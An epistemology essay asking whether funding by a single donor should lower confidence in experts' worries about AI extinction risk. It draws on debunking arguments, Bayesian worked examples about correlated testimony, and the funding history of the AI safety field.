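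Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, argues that learning what caused a belief lowers its justification much more often than other philosophers allow, though usually only a little. His argument concerns cases where the cause is not evidence for the belief and where, without that cause, the person wouldn't have held the belief on the same evidence. Joan's case meets both conditions, and Silva thinks she should become at least slightly less confident unless she learns something further that removes the worry.

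Silva's argument uses the example of a believer called Reggie. Reggie hears a lecture that gives about two dozen arguments for the existence of God, checks them carefully, and becomes very confident that God exists. He also believes, with good reason, that he is entitled to be that confident. Later he notices that such arguments mostly persuade people who, like him, had a religious upbringing. This bothers him, and his confidence slips slightly, which hardly anyone would call unreasonable. But suppose White was right that the information can't affect what Reggie is justified in believing. Then Reggie is still entitled to his old confidence and can still reasonably believe that he is. So he reasonably thinks he ought to be very confident, and reasonably fails to be. Silva says nobody can reasonably be in conflict with himself in this way, so the information must have lowered Reggie's justification.

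The argument is clever, but it depends on Silva's use of "reasonable" to describe people who aren't to blame for responding as they do. White could say that Reggie has good excuses for wavering and for his opinion of what he is entitled to, but deny that they excuse the combination. White suspected that any force these worries have comes from other people's disagreement. Silva's conclusion is still sensible, and it is milder than it sounds. If it lowers Joan's estimate from 20 percent to 18, it makes almost no difference to what she should do. A person can think the danger deserves serious attention at 18 percent, or at 5. A small loss of confidence matters more to someone who was barely persuaded.

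### If she was worried before the grant

Suppose Joan's belief is older than her grant. In 2021, when she was a school mathematics teacher and no foundation had heard of her, she wrote an email to her sister in which she put the chance of extinction at 20 percent and gave her reasons. She took the London job because of that belief. The grant can't have caused the belief or made it unjustified in 2021. The comparison with Toronto also becomes much weaker, because the two groups may have disagreed before they arrived.

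This is a good defence, and she can use it without relying on any argument about AI. But she needs the actual email, because if she only remembers having been worried, she may be misremembering in her own favour. The email also doesn't show why she was worried in 2021. She may have picked up the idea from a boyfriend or a novel, and then the same questions arise about that source.

The defence also covers only as much of her belief as she held at the time. If the email said 5 percent, the money may have contributed to the other 15 points, and she should look hardest at what she has read since the grant began. Even if it said 20, the grant may be keeping her there despite all that has happened in AI since 2021. If unpaid colleagues who also started at 20 percent have followed the same research and come down to 8, her refusal to move needs explaining, and the renewal is one possible explanation.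 If they have gone up to 30, the money does not seem to have made her more alarmed than they are. If she knows no such colleagues, she can go back to the email, see what she said would change her mind, and check whether any of it has happened.

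## The view that origins matter mainly to people who rely on experts

Roger White thought that news about where a belief came from matters mostly to people who rely on experts. Joan can reread the papers to see whether they still persuade her. Her sister Ruth, a nurse, hasn't read them and couldn't evaluate them if she did. Ruth worries about AI because Joan does, and Joan has spent two years looking into it.

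### The stuck fuel gauge

White's comparison was with a car's fuel gauge. A driver takes a needle pointing to "full" as evidence that the tank is full, because the amount of fuel normally determines where the needle points. If a mechanic tells her that the needle is stuck, she has another explanation of its position. It would point to "full" even if the tank were empty, so the reading is no longer evidence of how much fuel there is. The tank may still be full, but she'll have to find out some other way, such as by remembering when she last filled it.

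Ruth takes Joan's worry as evidence that there is something to worry about. If the foundation would have kept Joan worried whatever the facts about AI were, Joan's worry has another explanation, and Ruth should stop counting it as evidence.

White denied that this applies to Joan herself. When Joan considers whether AI is dangerous, she thinks about how companies train it and what the experiments found. She doesn't count her own belief that it is dangerous as further evidence. So if the grant makes that belief worthless as evidence, she loses nothing she was relying on and still has the experiments.

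He explores the comparison further in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012). To treat someone as a thermometer is to use her beliefs as a more or less reliable sign of the facts. If Joan also treats herself as a thermometer, it seems she can't trust her own view over a Toronto friend's unless she already had some reason to think she was more reliable, which is a demanding requirement for anyone with an unpopular opinion.

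White is right that Joan doesn't cite her own belief as evidence, but this protects her less than he thought, because she still relies on her own judgment of the experiments. Christensen (2016) points out in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc* that people often get evidence about how reliable their own thinking is. The resident who had been awake for 36 hours couldn't reasonably ignore the nurse's warning just because "I am well rested" was never one of the reasons for the diagnosis.

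So Joan sometimes has to treat herself as a gauge too. But she can recheck the reasoning, whereas Ruth can only go back to the opinion she held before she asked Joan.

### Whether the remaining worry is only disagreement

White thought that people like Joan feel uneasy because others disagree with them, and that learning what caused their belief gives them no further reason to worry. G. A. Cohen, for example, began to worry only when he noticed that philosophers from Harvard rejected what he had come to accept at Oxford. If White is right, Joan should be bothered by her friends in Toronto, who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent, and not by the grant.

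Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, defends a version of this view called the Disagreement Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, if learning about an arbitrary influence on a belief ever defeats the belief, it does so because disagreement matters. Mogensen sees two obstacles, though he thinks the hypothesis can overcome both. One is that in some troubling cases nobody seems to disagree. The other is that if disagreement alone explains why the belief is defeated, whether a person knows what influenced her seems to make no difference.

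White had considered the first obstacle. Vavova describes White's variation on Cohen's story, in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any students it had would reject the distinction. White agreed that Cohen should still worry, and said that this too was a worry about disagreement, because intelligent people would have disagreed if they had been there. Mogensen calls such disagreement "arbitrarily absent". If the Toronto department had lost its funding the year before Joan's friends were due to start, she could hardly take comfort from never having heard their objections.

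However, it is easy to imagine people who disagree with us, and most of this possible disagreement can't be a reason for doubt. Klenk (2018), in *Evolution and Moral Disagreement*, quotes Charles Darwin's suggestion that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Klenk doesn't think that evolution, by making such disagreement possible, gives us a reason to doubt all our moral beliefs. People in possible histories close to ours wouldn't disagree with us about all of morality, and those in histories remote enough to produce the morals of bees wouldn't be our epistemic peers, meaning people as well placed as we are to judge. Joan's case avoids this problem because the Joan who might have gone to Toronto has the same training and has read the same papers, so the Disagreement Hypothesis can explain why her opinion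 should count.

Vavova replies that even if every irrelevant influence comes with some possible disagreement, that correlation doesn't show that the disagreement is what should worry us. If an evil dictator has brainwashed everyone, nobody disagrees, but anyone who finds out about the brainwashing has an excellent reason for doubt. She adds that disagreement and irrelevant influence often point to different mistakes. When two people get different answers to a sum, one of them has probably just slipped, whereas a belief that follows someone's upbringing suggests a bias that may have affected many of their other beliefs. Her Good Independent Reason Principle covers both because she treats both as evidence of error.

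Vavova's reply seems right about money. Suppose Joan's foundation grows rich enough to hire everybody who studies AI risk, including her friends in Toronto, and they all end up at 20 percent. The disagreement is gone, but Joan has at least as much reason as before to worry about the money. A defender of the hypothesis could say that the researchers who would have disagreed are arbitrarily absent. But Joan can know that they would have disagreed only if she knows that the money changes the answers, and that is already a reason for doubt.

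### What one paid expert is worth

All the numbers in Ruth's story are invented, but they help with her problem. She cares about the claim that companies won't be able to control AI much more capable than people. Before she asks Joan, she thinks the claim has a 20 percent chance of being true. She also thinks that an expert like Joan, left to herself, would say yes 80 percent of the time if the claim were true and 20 percent if it were false.

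In 1,000 situations like this one, the claim would be true in 200, and Joan would say yes in 160 of those. It would be false in the other 800, and she would say yes in 160 of those too. So when Ruth hears a yes, it is as likely to be right as wrong, and her estimate should rise from 20 percent to 50.

Now Ruth learns about the grant and decides there is an even chance that, because of the money, Joan would have said yes whether or not the claim was true. In the 200 situations where the claim is true, Joan says yes in 100 because of the money and in 80 of the others. In the 800 where it is false, she says yes in 400 because of the money and in 80 of the others by honest mistake. The claim is therefore true in 180 of the 660 situations where Joan says yes, so Ruth's estimate should be about 27 percent.

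If Ruth is certain that the money determined the answer, she hears a yes in all 1,000 situations. The claim is true in 200 of them, so her confidence in it goes back to 20 percent.

The calculation is the same if the foundation hired someone who already agreed instead of changing anyone's mind, because whoever got the job would have told Ruth yes.

As with the doctor's fee, learning about the money can only undo the increase that came from trusting the expert, so Ruth's estimate never falls below the 20 percent she started with.

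The payment should lower Ruth's original estimate only if it is evidence about the risk itself. Suppose she thinks the foundation would rather not pay, and does so only when it can't find a competent expert who will say yes without pay. She thinks it could find such a volunteer 80 percent of the time if the claim were true, but only 40 percent of the time if it were false. The foundation then has to pay in 40 of the 200 situations where the claim is true, and in 480 of the 800 where it is false. The claim is true in 40 of those 520 cases, so learning that the foundation paid should lower her estimate to about 8 percent.

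The same thing can happen with a faulty instrument. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, imagine archaeologists who dig up a Roman pot in Britain and want to know whether it was made there or in Italy. A laboratory can test for a trace element found in British clay, but a few potters added a lot of that element to their pots, which therefore nearly always test as British wherever they were made. Normally, learning that a pot is contaminated in this way only makes the test useless. But if 80 percent of such pots come from Britain, the contamination is itself a reason to think the pot is British.

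An AI risk expert's salary isn't by itself a clue of this kind. Research is a full-time job, and people who study earthquakes get paid too. A paid endorsement is more suspicious because praising something takes little time, so if a company has to pay for it, it is fair to wonder why nobody would do it for free.

### Ten experts with one funder

Ruth might also ask nine of Joan's colleagues, who all say yes as well. Each yes is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the ten experts were honest and made their mistakes independently, their answers would raise Ruth's confidence in the claim from 20 percent to over 99.9 percent.

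But all ten get their money from the same foundation. Suppose there is one even chance of capture that covers all of them, so that either the money fixed every answer or it fixed none. If the claim is true, Ruth can hear ten yeses in two ways:

- The money fixed the answers, which has a probability of 0.5.
- The money didn't fix them, and ten honest experts all got it right. The probability of this is 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.05.

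That makes about 0.55 in all. If the claim is false, ten honest experts would almost never all get it wrong, so the probability of ten yeses is barely more than 0.5. Ruth's estimate should therefore be 0.2 × 0.55 ÷ (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.5), which is about 22 percent.

So ten experts move Ruth less than Joan did on her own, since Joan's yes, with the same chance of capture, took Ruth to 27 percent. This is because ten honest experts who are each right 80 percent of the time should rarely all agree. Even if the claim is true, Ruth should expect only about eight of them to say yes. When she hears ten yeses, the most likely explanation is that the money fixed the answers, and the chance of capture rises from 50 percent to about 98. A second yes raises her estimate slightly, to 28 percent, but each further yes lowers it.

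Gunn and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of police line-ups. In an honest line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect about half the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. In a biased line-up, perhaps because the other people in it look nothing like the culprit, 90 percent of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If only 1 line-up in 100 is biased, a court that starts out 50 percent sure of the suspect's guilt can never become 95 percent sure, however many witnesses unanimously identify him. If 1 in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses who all agree are weaker evidence than three.

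They connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, which tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, had to acquit a defendant if every judge found him guilty. The Talmud's reason is that the court had to wait until the next day in the hope of finding something in his favour. The rule also makes sense mathematically, for a different reason, because unanimity among 23 people who should sometimes disagree may mean that something has gone wrong with the trial.

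If each of the ten experts instead had a different funder, and each funder had its own even chance of having fixed the answer, ten yeses would raise Ruth's confidence to about 94 percent. Each expert would be as likely to be captured as before, but all ten would have to be captured separately to make all the answers worthless. So a critic who shows only that every worried expert has a funder has shown little about their agreement. It matters more whether they have the same funder, which is why the size of Coefficient Giving's share of the money gives Nirit Weiss-Blatt a better argument than the total does.

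Nobody has to conspire for this to happen. *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* makes a similar point about David Hume's argument against believing in miracles. Hume thought it always more likely that a witness was lying or deluded than that a miracle had occurred. The usual objection is that many witnesses who haven't colluded could still make the miracle believable. The paper replies that witnesses can lack the necessary independence without colluding. Joan and her colleagues may likewise never have discussed what to say to Ruth.

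### When agreement counts more than once

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett asks how surprising people's agreement would have been in advance. He imagines a student cheating in a logic exam by looking at the answers of three friends who are equally good at logic. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have the opposite one. The student would normally go with the majority, but if he saw Chad copy from Beth, the split is effectively one against one. Once he knew Beth's answer, he could have predicted Chad's with certainty, and Barnett says an opinion that predictable adds nothing to Beth's.

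The same problem can arise without copying. In another of his examples, millions of people tell a chicken's sex from its strut, using a method that is right 90 percent of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. When they all say that a particular chicken is male, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's verdict, even if they have never met and each discovered the method alone.

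This matters for AI because experts' views may not be independent even when the experts have different funders, which people who focus on the money can miss. If Joan's colleagues all formed their views by reading the same three papers and applying the same reasoning, agreement among ten of them may be little more evidence than the opinion of one, and funding them through ten foundations instead of one wouldn't help.

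On the other hand, philosophers have gone too far in dismissing dependent opinions. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues against Alvin Goldman's general principle that an expert who isn't independent of others adds nothing to what they have already said. Jennifer Lackey makes a similar objection, which Barnett discusses. Chad may have checked Beth's answer before copying it. If Beth is right five times out of six, and Chad catches half of her mistakes and never rejects a correct answer, his agreement raises the chance that her answer is right from 83 percent to 91 percent. Barnett can accept this, because if Chad sometimes finds mistakes, nobody could have been certain that he would agree.

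So a colleague who got his ideas from Joan may still give Ruth further evidence, if he looked for flaws in Joan's argument and would have told Ruth about any he found. But if the foundation's money discourages him from looking or from speaking up, his agreement adds no more than if he had simply copied Joan.

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes several ways in which people's reports can depend on one another, such as when people have seen the same evidence, share a background, or have talked to each other. In one example, two friends, Alex and Jessie, say that a storm is coming. The weather reports they rely on are right 80 percent of the time, and the friends don't always pass them on correctly. Hearing from Alex raises the chance of a storm from 50 percent to 68 percent. Hearing from Jessie as well raises it to 82 percent if she used a different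 weather report, but only to 76 percent if she used the same one. Jessie still helps when they used the same report because she makes it more likely that Alex passed it on correctly, but she adds no evidence that the report itself was right.

Joan's colleagues do much the same for Ruth when they all describe the same experiment. Their agreement is good evidence of what the experiment found, but much weaker evidence that it was sensible to run.

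### What dissent restores

Ruth would do better to find a dissenter. Suppose nine of the ten experts say yes and one says no. If the money had fixed all the answers, nobody would have said no, so Ruth can rule out capture. She can then treat all ten answers as honest, and because nine of them are yes, her estimate rises from 22 percent to about 99.99 percent.

A narrow majority among experts Ruth knows to be honest can persuade her more than unanimity among experts whose honesty she doubts. Six yeses and four noes from honest experts would take her to 80 percent. A five–five split would leave her at 20 percent because the two sides cancel out, and more noes than yeses would take her below 20. Knowing that the experts are honest therefore doesn't always help the side they were paid to support.

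These results depend on capture always working on either everyone or no one. In practice, funding would probably fail to sway a few people, or the foundation might keep one sceptic on staff for appearances. The last column of the table gives the results if captured experts say yes 95 percent of the time, whether or not the claim is true.

| Answers from ten experts with one funder | Ruth's estimate if capture fixes every answer | Ruth's estimate if captured experts say yes 95% of the time |
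|---|---|---|
| 10 yes | 22% | 23% |
| 9 yes, 1 no | 99.99% | 32% |
| 8 yes, 2 no | 99.9% | 56% |
| 7 yes, 3 no | 98% | 82% |
| 6 yes, 4 no | 80% | 77% |
| 5 yes, 5 no | 20% | 20% |

A single dissenter is much weaker evidence here, because a captured group would sometimes produce one. It would be unlikely to produce three, so seven yeses and three noes now persuade Ruth more than any other result. The dissent also has to be about something the funder cares about. If Joan's colleagues argue over whether AI will be dangerous in ten years or twenty, Ruth learns only that they are free to disagree about timing.

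The assumption that captured experts ignore the facts matters even more, because money may only tilt their judgment. Suppose that, when captured, each expert says yes 95 percent of the time if the claim is true and 80 percent of the time if it is false. These experts are badly biased, but ten yeses from them would still take Ruth to about 62 percent, rather than 22, because at least one of them would probably have said no if the claim were false. Anyone who says that unanimity among funded experts is worthless is assuming that money determines their answers almost completely.

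The calculation also assumes that, apart from the money, the experts make their mistakes independently. They probably don't, since they read the same papers. This makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right, but also weaker evidence that funders have captured them, because honest people who share the same sources will often be unanimous. Ruth can't take ten yeses as proof that somebody bought the experts. She needs to know how often experts in the field agree about things that no donor cares about.

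### Nearly everyone is partly a listener

One objection to White's distinction between people who use a belief as evidence and people who hold it for their own reasons is that hardly anyone can check the arguments about AI unaided. Joan has a doctorate in computer science but has never trained one of the largest models. She relies on a company's account of how its systems behaved in testing, and on an economist's forecast of how fast companies will adopt them. If the stuck gauge is a problem only for people who rely on what others tell them, it is still a problem for her.

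The objection is correct, but White's distinction still applies to the parts of a person's case for a belief, though seldom to the person as a whole.

Suppose Joan's case depends on two claims. One is a step in the reasoning that she has worked through herself and is 90 percent sure of. The other is a result about what goes on inside AI models, which is outside her field, so she asks a colleague. If she'd be 50 percent sure of the result on the word of a colleague with no stake in it, she should be about 45 percent sure of both claims (0.9 × 0.5), assuming the claims are independent. If there's an even chance that money determined the colleague's answer, and she started with the same confidence as Ruth, she can be only 27 percent sure of the result and about 25 percent sure of both. The colleague's funding lowers her confidence in both by 20 points. Her own funding is a separate problem,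 and affects how far she should trust her 90 percent.

Ruth doesn't rely entirely on experts either. She can't judge an experiment on a language model, but she can tell whether a conclusion follows from what Joan has told her, and she may notice if Joan answers a different question from the one Ruth asked. As a nurse, she may also know more than Joan about how people behave when a machine's advice is usually right. How much the funding should worry her depends on how much of her belief rests only on what funded experts have told her.

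In practice neither sister can work this out exactly. Pilditch and colleagues add a third friend, Danny, who has heard from Alex and Jessie and passes on a single opinion about the storm. To know how much weight to give Danny's opinion, a listener has to know whether the other two used the same weather report and, if they did, whether Danny realised and allowed for it. The standard method they use to calculate the effects of dependence can't determine this, because somebody has to specify by hand how Danny allows for the shared report. They add that in a real social network people don't know who has been talking to whom. An opinion about AI that reaches Ruth through a newspaper may have passed through a dozen people in Danny's position, some of whom may have received grants.

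She can still ask better questions than how many experts agree, such as who pays the experts in a survey and whether anyone on the same payroll has disagreed and kept the job. Joan can ask the same about the results she takes on trust. If one of her friends in Toronto, who thinks the worry is overblown, tells her that the result about AI models is sound, she has more reason to believe it than if all nine of her colleagues had said so.

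## Whether money changes minds or selects people who already agree

When Ruth asked Joan's colleagues about AI, her calculations came out the same whether the foundation had changed their minds or hired people who already agreed. The difference matters to the colleagues, because someone who changed her mind for money has a reason to distrust her own opinion, while someone hired for an opinion she already held may have no such reason.

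Roger White has an example that separates changing minds from selecting people who already agree. Adam throws a party and admits only people who believe some claim *p*. His door policy explains why everyone in the room believes *p*, but not why any particular guest does. Each guest believed it before she arrived and would still have believed it if she had stayed at home.

Suppose 1,000 researchers know enough about AI to have an opinion on whether it could cause extinction, and 100 of them are worried that it could. A foundation creates a field of AI safety by hiring 80 of those 100. A reporter who calls everyone in the new field will find that all 80 are worried, although 90 percent of the 1,000 researchers aren't and nobody has changed their mind.

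The unanimity is worthless as evidence, as it was when the donor hired 200 people on condition that they were worried. The hiring doesn't change how much evidence the original figure of 100 in 1,000 provides. Each of the 80 also keeps her own reasons. If she worries because she found a flaw in how companies train their models, the flaw is still there, and a critic who has shown only that the foundation hired selectively hasn't shown that she believes in the danger for the money.

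Now suppose the foundation hires 80 of the 1,000 at random. About eight of them will already be worried, and the salary changes the minds of the other 72. The field itself looks the same as in the first case, since all 80 experts are worried, but the whole profession now has 172 worried people instead of 100.

### How a sponsor can bias a field of honest researchers

Researchers train the people who replace them, so a decision about whom to fund can affect what the next generation believes. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) use a medical disaster and a computer model to show how this can happen.

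In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks. But he warned that the available drugs could make the irregularities worse, and his group judged a drug by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and judged a drug by whether the heartbeat became regular, which takes days or weeks to establish rather than years. The drug companies went to Morganroth and Winkle. The companies also organised a conference on how the US regulator should evaluate these drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. His measure of success gradually became standard, even among researchers with no industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people.

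Holman and Bruner stress that Morganroth was not a hack. He recommended the same methods before and after the companies started paying him. Winkle did change his mind. When he found signs of deadly side effects, he began testing the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. They didn't need to win him back, because they could keep paying people who still agreed with them.

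The researchers in the model are simulated, and funding has no direct effect on their beliefs. This rules out a sceptic's objection that the money must have influenced them without their noticing. Twenty of them choose between giving patients a drug, which works 45 percent of the time, and no treatment, which works 50 percent of the time.

1. In each round, every researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option she thinks is better. She then revises her beliefs in light of her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.
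2. Researchers measure success in different ways, so the drug looks better by some methods than by others.
3. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look good enough, for example by giving it a success rate above 48 percent.
4. Occasionally a researcher leaves. Her replacement learns a method from someone already in the field, and is more likely to learn it from someone who runs many trials.

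To see how much the last step can matter, suppose 20 researchers, each running 75 trials a round, could train a newcomer, and five of them use methods the company likes. Without the company's money, the newcomer has a 25 percent chance of learning one of those methods. If the company pays for 100 extra trials by each of the five, her chance rises to about 44 percent, because they now run 875 of the 2,000 trials.

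In the simulations, even modest funding from the company made the researchers significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and larger sums reduced that likelihood further. When everyone measured success in the same way, the company had nobody to favour, so its money had no effect. Even without a company, variety in methods did some harm, because some researchers honestly measured the drug as better than nothing.

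Public money could make matters even worse. When Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that funded the most productive researchers, its money went mostly to researchers the company already favoured, who were productive partly because the company had paid for their trials. The agency improved matters only if it ignored company-funded trials when deciding whom to fund.

This last result may apply to AI safety. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of data on the field's growth, finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national bodies joined what had been a "one-donor field". New funders ought to make experts' opinions more independent, but the new institutes will repeat the first donor's choices if they hire people for publications that donor paid for.

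The model can't show that anyone has exaggerated the danger from AI, because Holman and Bruner stipulated that the drug was the worse option. If the company had favoured the better one, the same process would have helped the researchers find the truth. But the model does make White's party less reassuring. The first 80 recruits keep their reasons, but their students learn from a body of research that a donor's preferences have shaped, and may reach the wrong answer even if they reason well.

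### Whether the worry came before the grants

If money persuaded people to worry about AI, they should have started worrying after the money arrived. The idea that AI could be dangerous is older than the grants. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that the catastrophe of machine dominance would come "nearer and nearer" as machines improved.

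The first organisations had some money, but not much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had turned to preventing an AI catastrophe by 2005, and Campos and Schiff name the investor Peter Thiel as its lead donor. In 2009, Katja Grace counted about twenty people near San Francisco who were worried about AI. Even in 2015, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of only about $1 million, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

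The larger grants began that year. In January, Elon Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which held a competition for research proposals. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 in August and described the competition as the first to explicitly seek to fund mainstream academic work on the subject. A year later it gave $5.5 million towards a new centre at Berkeley led by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, which *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls its biggest grant to the field up to then. Russell had already agreed publicly that getting AI to share human values was a real problem, so he, at least, was worried before he received the grant.

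This chronology refutes the claim that donors' money created the worry, but it is little help in explaining why people joined later. *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, a post on the field's history, dates the basic ideas to before 2016 and the building of careers and organisations to after it. Anyone who started worrying in 2019 therefore did so when jobs in AI safety already existed.

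One of the best-documented changes of mind about AI risk is that of a funder, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then led Open Philanthropy. In his 2016 Open Philanthropy memo, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls first hearing about AI risk in 2007. He found the subject fascinating, but hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's arguments, and he took this as a sign that the experts had strong objections. In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI. His best guess at the experts' objection was that advanced AI might work as a tool that answers questions, rather than as an agent that pursues goals of its own.

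After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked in AI. He came to think that people in the field were mostly uninterested in the risk or afraid of seeming unserious, and that they had no particular refutation of it. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger, in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore it or criticize it harshly. Instead, it got a good deal of respectful attention, and he saw no AI researcher make his objection about tools. By early 2015 he thought the risk was real, and Open Philanthropy's grants came after that.

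Nobody paid Karnofsky to reach this conclusion, but his friendships may have influenced him. He says that his changing social circle was a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. In Coefficient Giving's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2016, he says that the technical advisers he had talked to most about how soon AI might transform the world were close friends: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He concedes that they were not a representative sample of researchers and that relying too heavily on their thinking was risky.

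His candour is admirable, but people are poor judges of how much their friends have influenced them, so the dated record is better evidence. Because Karnofsky wrote down his objections in 2012, anyone can check which of them he later gave up and what happened in between. Much of what changed his mind was public and would have surprised anyone who shared his earlier view. It was also largely other people's reactions to the arguments, so in this respect he was more like Ruth than Joan.

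Karnofsky then decided that in future he would give more weight to arguments that effective altruists took seriously, and count a lack of expert support less heavily against them. He also thought that one of the best things a philanthropist could do was to support communities that "deeply share the philanthropist's values and goals". This is not quite the same as Adam's door policy, because someone can share Karnofsky's goal of doing as much good as possible and still think that AI is fairly safe. But effective altruists were already unusually worried about AI, so a funder who recruited among them would end up with many worried people even without asking anyone's opinion of the risk.

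### What the 2015 competition changed

Nearly 300 applicants entered the Future of Life Institute's competition, and 37 projects received money. A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy reviewed the results and found signs of both selection and influence.

Eight grants went to effective altruists who would probably have done similar work anyway, so the money rewarded people who already cared about the subject. Another nine projects looked promising and probably wouldn't have happened without the competition, so the money seems to have changed what those researchers did, though not necessarily what they believed. Open Philanthropy also thought the competition had prompted people in neighbouring fields to consider working on safety and had made the subject seem more legitimate, though it couldn't say by how much.

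Its staff had become more concerned about researchers who describe their work as AI safety to get a grant and then do what they would have done anyway. If ten of the 37 teams did this, a count of safety researchers would rise by ten teams, even though the grants to those teams had neither changed anyone's mind nor gone to anyone who was already worried.

Legitimacy can also make survey results misleading. Karnofsky had found AI researchers reluctant to discuss the risk for fear of looking silly. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 researchers are worried but only 40 will admit it. Then a few famous universities accept grants to study the danger, and the other 60 speak up. Surveys before and after would show the number of worried researchers rising from 40 to 100, and a critic would reasonably suspect that the money had persuaded them, when it had only made them less embarrassed. If Karnofsky's impression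 was right, the pressure to conform in mainstream AI research before 2015 discouraged worry about the risk.

Open Philanthropy's account of its 2015 grant also gives a small example of how the hope of money can affect what people report. While its staff were deciding how much to give, the Future of Life Institute told them roughly how many high-quality proposals it had received. When the staff read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. They attributed such problems to a "built-in tension" in working with a group that was also asking them for money and so had a reason to make things look good. The estimate had nothing to do with anyone's views on extinction, and the institute needn't have been dishonest. But a researcher whose grant is up for renewal has much the same reason to describe her results in the way her funder would like.

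*A genealogy of AI safety* finds that scientific attention often doesn't follow grant money. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, had received about 37 times as much attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, while AI governance had fewer publications than its funding would predict. This counts against the idea that donors can simply buy the research they want. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because AI companies also employ interpretability researchers, whose salaries aren't included in grant totals.

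### Friends, jobs and people who leave

The field now has organisations whose job is to bring people in. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a Coefficient Giving staff member describes the team's task as, roughly, increasing the amount of talent that aims to prevent global catastrophes. The team has funded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and training programmes, workshops and university groups. If a student comes to one of these groups with no opinion about AI and leaves worried, she is like a guest who came to believe *p* at Adam's party, rather than one he admitted because she already believed it.

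Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, examine how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself by looking at four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary computer science student, interested in ethics, who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and takes a job building language models. One day she realises that the community behind her major life decisions is also increasingly shaping how companies, journalists and governments think about AI. Ahmed and colleagues argue that building the community and producing its research reinforce each other. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of research practice, draws on their study for its points about the community's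 heavy reliance on trust and reputation and the danger of a monoculture.

This is a plausible picture of how people come to worry about AI after meeting the community, but it doesn't show what changes their minds. Within a year or two, the student gets the arguments, a reading list from people who found them convincing, new friends and the prospect of a job, and any of these might have changed the student's mind. Communities also pass on true beliefs in this way. Medical students read what their teachers assign, make friends with other medical students and need senior doctors to think well of them, and most of what they learn about medicine is right.

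Grace's own change of mind took years. In her worldspiritsockpuppet post, she recalls that on a trip to the San Francisco area, one person argued strongly that she should put AI ahead of causes such as climate change. During her stay there in 2009, she argued a lot with people who worried about AI and still wasn't very convinced. By 2014 she had joined MIRI and thought AI risk was at least fairly plausibly the most important thing to work on. The field had little money in those years, so money probably didn't persuade her. But she had spent much of that time among people who cared about AI risk, so her story fits persuasion by friends about as well as persuasion by argument.

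She also remembers a debate at an effective altruist weekend in 2013 about whether global poverty, animal welfare or extinction risk was the best cause. The audience moved towards extinction risk. No one in the audience stood to get a grant by changing sides, so speeches alone can apparently shift opinion, at least among people who choose to attend such an event.

Some insiders complain that the community has become too sure of itself. Carla Zoe Cremer, who had warned effective altruists about this before, wrote in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) that they had grown "increasingly insular, confident, and ignorant". At a Halloween gathering in 2022, she recalls, someone joked that the best effective altruist costume would be a crypto crash, and everyone laughed. Within weeks FTX, one of the movement's main sources of money, had collapsed. Her criticism concerns the whole movement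 rather than its views on AI, but people who can overlook a danger to their own funding can also miss flaws in arguments they favour. Campos and Schiff report a similar criticism, that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and trace it partly to the online rationalist community around Yudkowsky. They also say that this community values openness to inconvenient truths, though a group can sincerely value that and still resist some of those truths more than others.

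Newcomers may also rarely hear outside objections. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats AI safety and AI ethics as separate research silos, the first heavily influenced by effective altruism. A student who reads only one of these literatures will know its arguments much better than the other's replies to them.

A group can also become more unanimous because doubters leave. In *Here are my rules of thumb for improving communication*, someone who found a community among effective altruists around 2015 says that the movement's growing focus on human-level AI has left them "disappointed, disturbed, and alienated". If a group has 60 worried members and 40 unworried ones, and half of the unworried ones leave, the worried share rises from 60 to 75 percent, again without anyone changing their mind.

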